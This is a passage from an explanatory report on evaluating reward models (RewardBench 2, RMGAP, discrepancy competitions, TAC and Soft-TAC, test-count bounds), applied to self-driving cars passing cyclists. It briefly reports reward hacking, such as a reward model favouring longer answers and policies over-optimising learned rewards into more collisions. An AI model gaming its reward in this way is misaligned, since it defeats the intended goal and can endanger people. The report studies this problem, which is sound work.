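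Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best one averaged 84%, but its results ranged from 98% at rejecting off-topic answers to 66% at judging whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u.

One part of the benchmark also tests the size of reward gaps. Counting only which option comes first doesn't measure these gaps. For example, the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. A good reward model should score them all above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Similarly, waiting behind a cyclist and passing wide may both be acceptable, so they should get similar scores, far above the score for a close pass.

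*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models change their choice of answer when the request changes. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers to the same question, written by language models in different styles. Each answer is paired with a request that only it suits. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants a legal definition, and a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each request also has two paraphrases, so each item has 12 requests in total.

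Zhou and Li tested 24 model set-ups. The most accurate, a large general-purpose language model that ranked four answers at once, picked the right one 49.27% of the time. It gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a request only 16% of the time. A much smaller model built to give rewards was almost as accurate (49.16%) and gave the same ranking 58% of the time.

The test covers writing style in machine-written text. Because language models, not real users, decided which answer suited each request, some of the errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. The consistency check needs no labels, so it would be easy to adapt for driving. A carmaker could mirror a scene or repaint a parked van and count how often the reward model changes its choice. It could also add something that ought to change the choice, such as ice on the road. This second check would catch a model that always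 preferred the slower path, which would pass the first perfectly.

### Cases on which reward models disagree

A fixed benchmark contains only the cases its designers thought to include. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead searched a large unlabelled collection for cases on which two reward models disagree most. They rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For models A and B and two answers $a_1$ and $a_2$, the discrepancy is

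$$\big|\,[s_A(a_1) - s_A(a_2)] - [s_B(a_1) - s_B(a_2)]\,\big|$$

If model A gives a close pass 0.9 and waiting 0.2, while model B gives them 0.1 and 0.8, the discrepancy is 1.4. If both models give 0.9 and 0.2, the discrepancy is zero, even if both are wrong. Like any search for disagreement, this method cannot detect mistakes that both models make.

The team compared ten reward models, which form 45 pairs, and for each pair selected the ten cases on which the two models disagreed most. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the 450 cases. The models' ranking was very different from their ranking on RewardBench 2. The model with the highest score in Malik and colleagues' results came last here, agreeing with the judge on only 25% of its cases, while the top model agreed on 92%.

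These percentages only compare the models with each other. When two models rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, one must be right and the other wrong, so the average stays near 50% (49.9% for these ten figures) however good the models are. A competition like this can show which of two reward models is better on the pairs they rank differently, but not whether either is good enough to use.

The test result also depends on the preferences of the language model used as the judge. In one published example, both answers correctly explain that lemmings don't commit mass suicide. The judge chose the answer that the team describes as more comprehensive, and choosing the other counted as an error. Three researchers checked 200 cases, and their majority agreed with the judge on 94.5%, so the preference wasn't peculiar to the language model, though people who care less about thoroughness may not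 share it.

For driving, the method's main attraction is that it saves raters time. Labelling every pair of answers in the collection would have taken 10,000 judgements instead of 450. A carmaker could run two reward models over millions of recorded scenes and show raters only the scenes where the models disagree most. Luo and colleagues also trained another reward model on such cases, which raised its RewardBench 2 score from 57% to 60% but lowered its safety score from 78% to 76%. Once a developer has trained a model on these cases, they can no longer serve as an independent test of it.

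### Comparing one reward with another

A developer can also compare reward functions directly. The best-known measure, EPIC, dates from 2021. It first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best, such as a bonus that a car earns on approaching a junction and pays back on leaving it. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a sample of situations and actions, and turns it into a distance:

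$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and opposite rewards a distance of 1. Two later measures, DARD and STARC, refine this idea. DARD focuses on changes that could plausibly happen in the environment, and the STARC distance gives an upper limit on how much true reward a policy could lose.

All of these measures need a reference reward known to be right to show that a learned reward is good. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* rejects them for this reason. A video game's scoring system provides such a reference, but driving and triage have none, and a developer who had one wouldn't need raters. The measures can still compare two learned rewards, such as one fitted to drivers' labels and one fitted to cyclists' labels, but a small distance would show only that the two rewards are similar.

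Even with a perfect reference, the result depends on which cases are sampled. Suppose two rewards agree on every ordinary case, giving 0 to half of them and 1 to the other half, but one gives a collision −10 and the other gives it +1. If collisions make up one case in a million, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.9998 and the distance is about 0.01.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) replaces the reference reward with a person's choices:

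$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts those tied only for the person. The TAC runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it is twice the accuracy minus one, so a reward that matches 90% of choices has a TAC of 0.8. Like accuracy, it counts every pair equally, however serious the mistake.

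TAC seems to help people who write rewards by hand. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. Those who saw the TAC of each attempt produced landers that succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 20% for those who didn't, but the groups were very small.

The same team turned TAC into a training loss, called Soft-TAC:

$$L = 1 - \text{average of } y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_A - G_B)\big)$$

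$G_A$ and $G_B$ are the total rewards of the two trajectories, $y$ is 1 if the person preferred A and −1 if the person preferred B, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the function rises. This loss differs most from the Bradley–Terry loss when a label strongly contradicts the model's scores. If the model scores the rejected trajectory 5 points higher, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to that gap has a magnitude of 0.99. With $\alpha$ at 1, the Soft-TAC gradient is about 0.0002, so the label has practically no effect on training. This is useful when the label is a mistake, but in driving, the contradicting label could be the only one in the data that involves a hidden lorry.

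### From one racetrack to another

The team tested Soft-TAC in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They took 56 solo drives by the game's built-in drivers on the Circuit de la Sarthe and produced 1,429 preference labels by treating the faster drive as the better one. They then learned the weight on progress along the track and left the rest of the reward unchanged. Soft-TAC set this weight at about 7, compared with 1 in the game's default reward and 0.5 with the usual loss.

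Policies trained with the Soft-TAC reward lapped Sarthe in 271 seconds on average, against 276 with the default reward and 278 with a reward learned using the usual loss. The team then used the same Soft-TAC reward to train new policies on Lago Maggiore, which has more complicated corners and changes in height. These policies averaged 135.9 seconds a lap, against 136.3 with the default reward and 137.4 with the usual loss.

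This success is only weak evidence that a learned reward would work for a road car. A heavier weight on progress produced fast laps on both tracks, which is unsurprising because progress means much the same thing on each. The labels came from lap times, so the test didn't check whether a reward learned from human judgements would transfer. The policy was also retrained on the second track, so the test doesn't show that a policy trained only on the first track could cope there.

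The racing and landing results together are more informative about TAC itself.

| Task | Reward | TAC | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | The game's own | 0.62 | 100% successful |
| Landing | Learned with Soft-TAC | 0.81 to 0.88 | 70% successful |
| Fast driving | Learned with the usual loss | 0.965 | 278-second laps |
| Fast driving | Learned with Soft-TAC | 0.97 | 271-second laps |
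| Timid driving | Learned with Soft-TAC | About −0.27 | Fewer collisions than with the default reward |

A reward can rank finished trajectories well but guide learning badly, or rank them badly but guide learning well. The game's own landing reward matched the expert's choices least well but produced the best landers. The two rewards for fast driving had almost the same TAC, yet the lap times of the resulting policies differed by seven seconds. The timid-driving reward's rankings contradicted the labels more often than they matched them, but it produced the style the team wanted.

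A reward can agree closely with the labels and still be unsafe. When the labels favoured aggressive driving, Soft-TAC reduced the penalty for collisions to almost nothing. The resulting policies had about 24 collisions per race, compared with 9 under the default reward.

### Does a good score predict a good policy?

Larger studies of language models also find that how well a benchmark predicts a reward model's performance depends on how developers use the reward. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of their picks, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model chooses among candidate answers.

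When the team trained policies on 17 of the reward models, however, the benchmark helped only to identify the weakest. Reward models scoring from 50% to 69% produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring ones hardly improved the policy, because they had been built from a different language model than the policy had. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts.

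Other studies also found that a high benchmark rank is weak evidence. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar benchmark scores, and the learned reward rose steadily when a policy was trained on either, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model's susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more than its benchmark score. The paper's smallest reward model, for example, encouraged longer answers.

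Benchmarks predict a reward model's performance better when they resemble its intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies on 17 reward models. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while scores on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained over 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a similar advantage for its own benchmark of personal preferences. Both comparisons may be biased towards the benchmarks the papers introduced, but the pattern is plausible. A carmaker should therefore expect a test on the roads its cars will use to predict performance better than a general ranking.

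*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the gap between a reward model's accuracy and the results of training with it. Accuracy counts all errors equally, but they affect training differently. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can help, because it keeps the policy from getting stuck on that answer. Errors about answers the policy almost never gives have little effect. The team's modified accuracy measures, which account for these differences, usually predicted training results better, though sometimes still weakly.

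The claim about rare answers needs care where an error can kill. The proof uses a simplified policy and says that errors on a set of rare outputs change the policy's probabilities by at most $\epsilon$ up to training time $T$, provided that the set's starting probability is no more than

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest error and $B$ is the largest size of the features that describe an output. With $\Delta$ at 2, $B$ and $T$ at 1, and $\epsilon$ at 1%, the outputs must start out rarer than one in 2 million. Doubling the training time lowers that limit to about one in 50 billion. The overtake on the blind bend in the earlier example started at one in 1,000, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it. A change of 1% could also mean an extra crash in every hundred encounters.

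A test of a trained policy is evidence only about the combination of reward model, starting policy and training method used. A carmaker that replaces its planner needs to train and test again, even if it keeps the same reward model. McKinney and colleagues' experiments with new policies also suggest this.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Testing the policy still leaves the problem of rare failures. Suppose a planner gets through $n$ independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

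$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a learned reward were tested on 479 cases, the number of frames with public scores for Waymo's RFS, and had no failures, the test would bound its failure rate at about 0.6%, or one failure in every 160 cases. Any failure during the test raises the number of cases needed to establish the same bound.

| Failures during the test | Cases needed to bound the rate at 1% | Cases needed to bound it at one in a million |
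|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 470 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 630 | 6.3 million |

A simulator can easily produce 3 million cases, for example by varying the speed of the lorry in each of the 479 scenes. But if the planner's mistakes depend mostly on the layout of the road, those cases provide little more evidence than 479 independent ones. The simulator may also omit a hazard. If that hazard occurs in one real case in 100,000 and always makes the planner fail, the true failure rate is at least ten times the bound that the simulation seemed to establish.

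Leaving out awkward cases has a similar effect. Both raters in the Southampton racing-game study skipped the same 29% of pairs, so a reward model that was right about all the others could still have been wrong about every skipped pair.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence too. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of its planner, each bad enough that it has only a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. A company that releases that version and reports only its test would be claiming far more confidence than the evidence supports.

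Deliberately selecting test cases that contain a hazard can save work if the developer knows how common the hazard is. The hidden lorries in the earlier example appear in one decision in 10,000, so testing 300 such cases without a failure bounds their contribution to the overall failure rate at one in a million. The bound covers only hidden lorries, and it holds only if the 300 cases are representative.

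### A test programme for passing cyclists

A developer testing a reward for how a car passes cyclists should start with the tests that take the least work, because they can rule out a bad reward before anyone trains a policy on it. The developer would set aside labels from cities, weather conditions and groups of raters not used in training, including cyclists, and fix the pass marks before seeing any results. The next step would be to check that the reward model's choices stay the same when a scene is mirrored and change when the road is icy. Raters would settle the cases where its choices differ most from those of a differently trained model.

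If the reward passes, the developer would train several policies on it from scratch, using the planner intended for the road. Some should train for longer than planned, to show how soon the driving gets worse. The policies need closed-loop trials in which other road users react, preferably in a simulator not used in their training. The measures of success should be separate from the learned reward, because the policies may have over-optimised it. Raters could compare the new driving with the old without knowing which is which.

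Supervised driving on real roads would come next, but it can't quickly show whether the cars have more fatal events than human drivers do. If human drivers have about one fatal event per 100 million miles, as Liu and Feng estimate, a company would need about 300 million miles without one to show at 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. Until then, it has to rely on more common events, such as hard braking near cyclists, and on evidence that these events predict injuries. Medical outcome data are also incomplete, because a hospital learns how long the patient who received a kidney survived with it, but not how long the patient it passed over would have survived with the same kidney.

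Raters should keep reviewing the car's decisions after its release. Some of the decisions they see should be chosen at random, because an alarm based on the reward model won't flag a close pass that the model scores highly.
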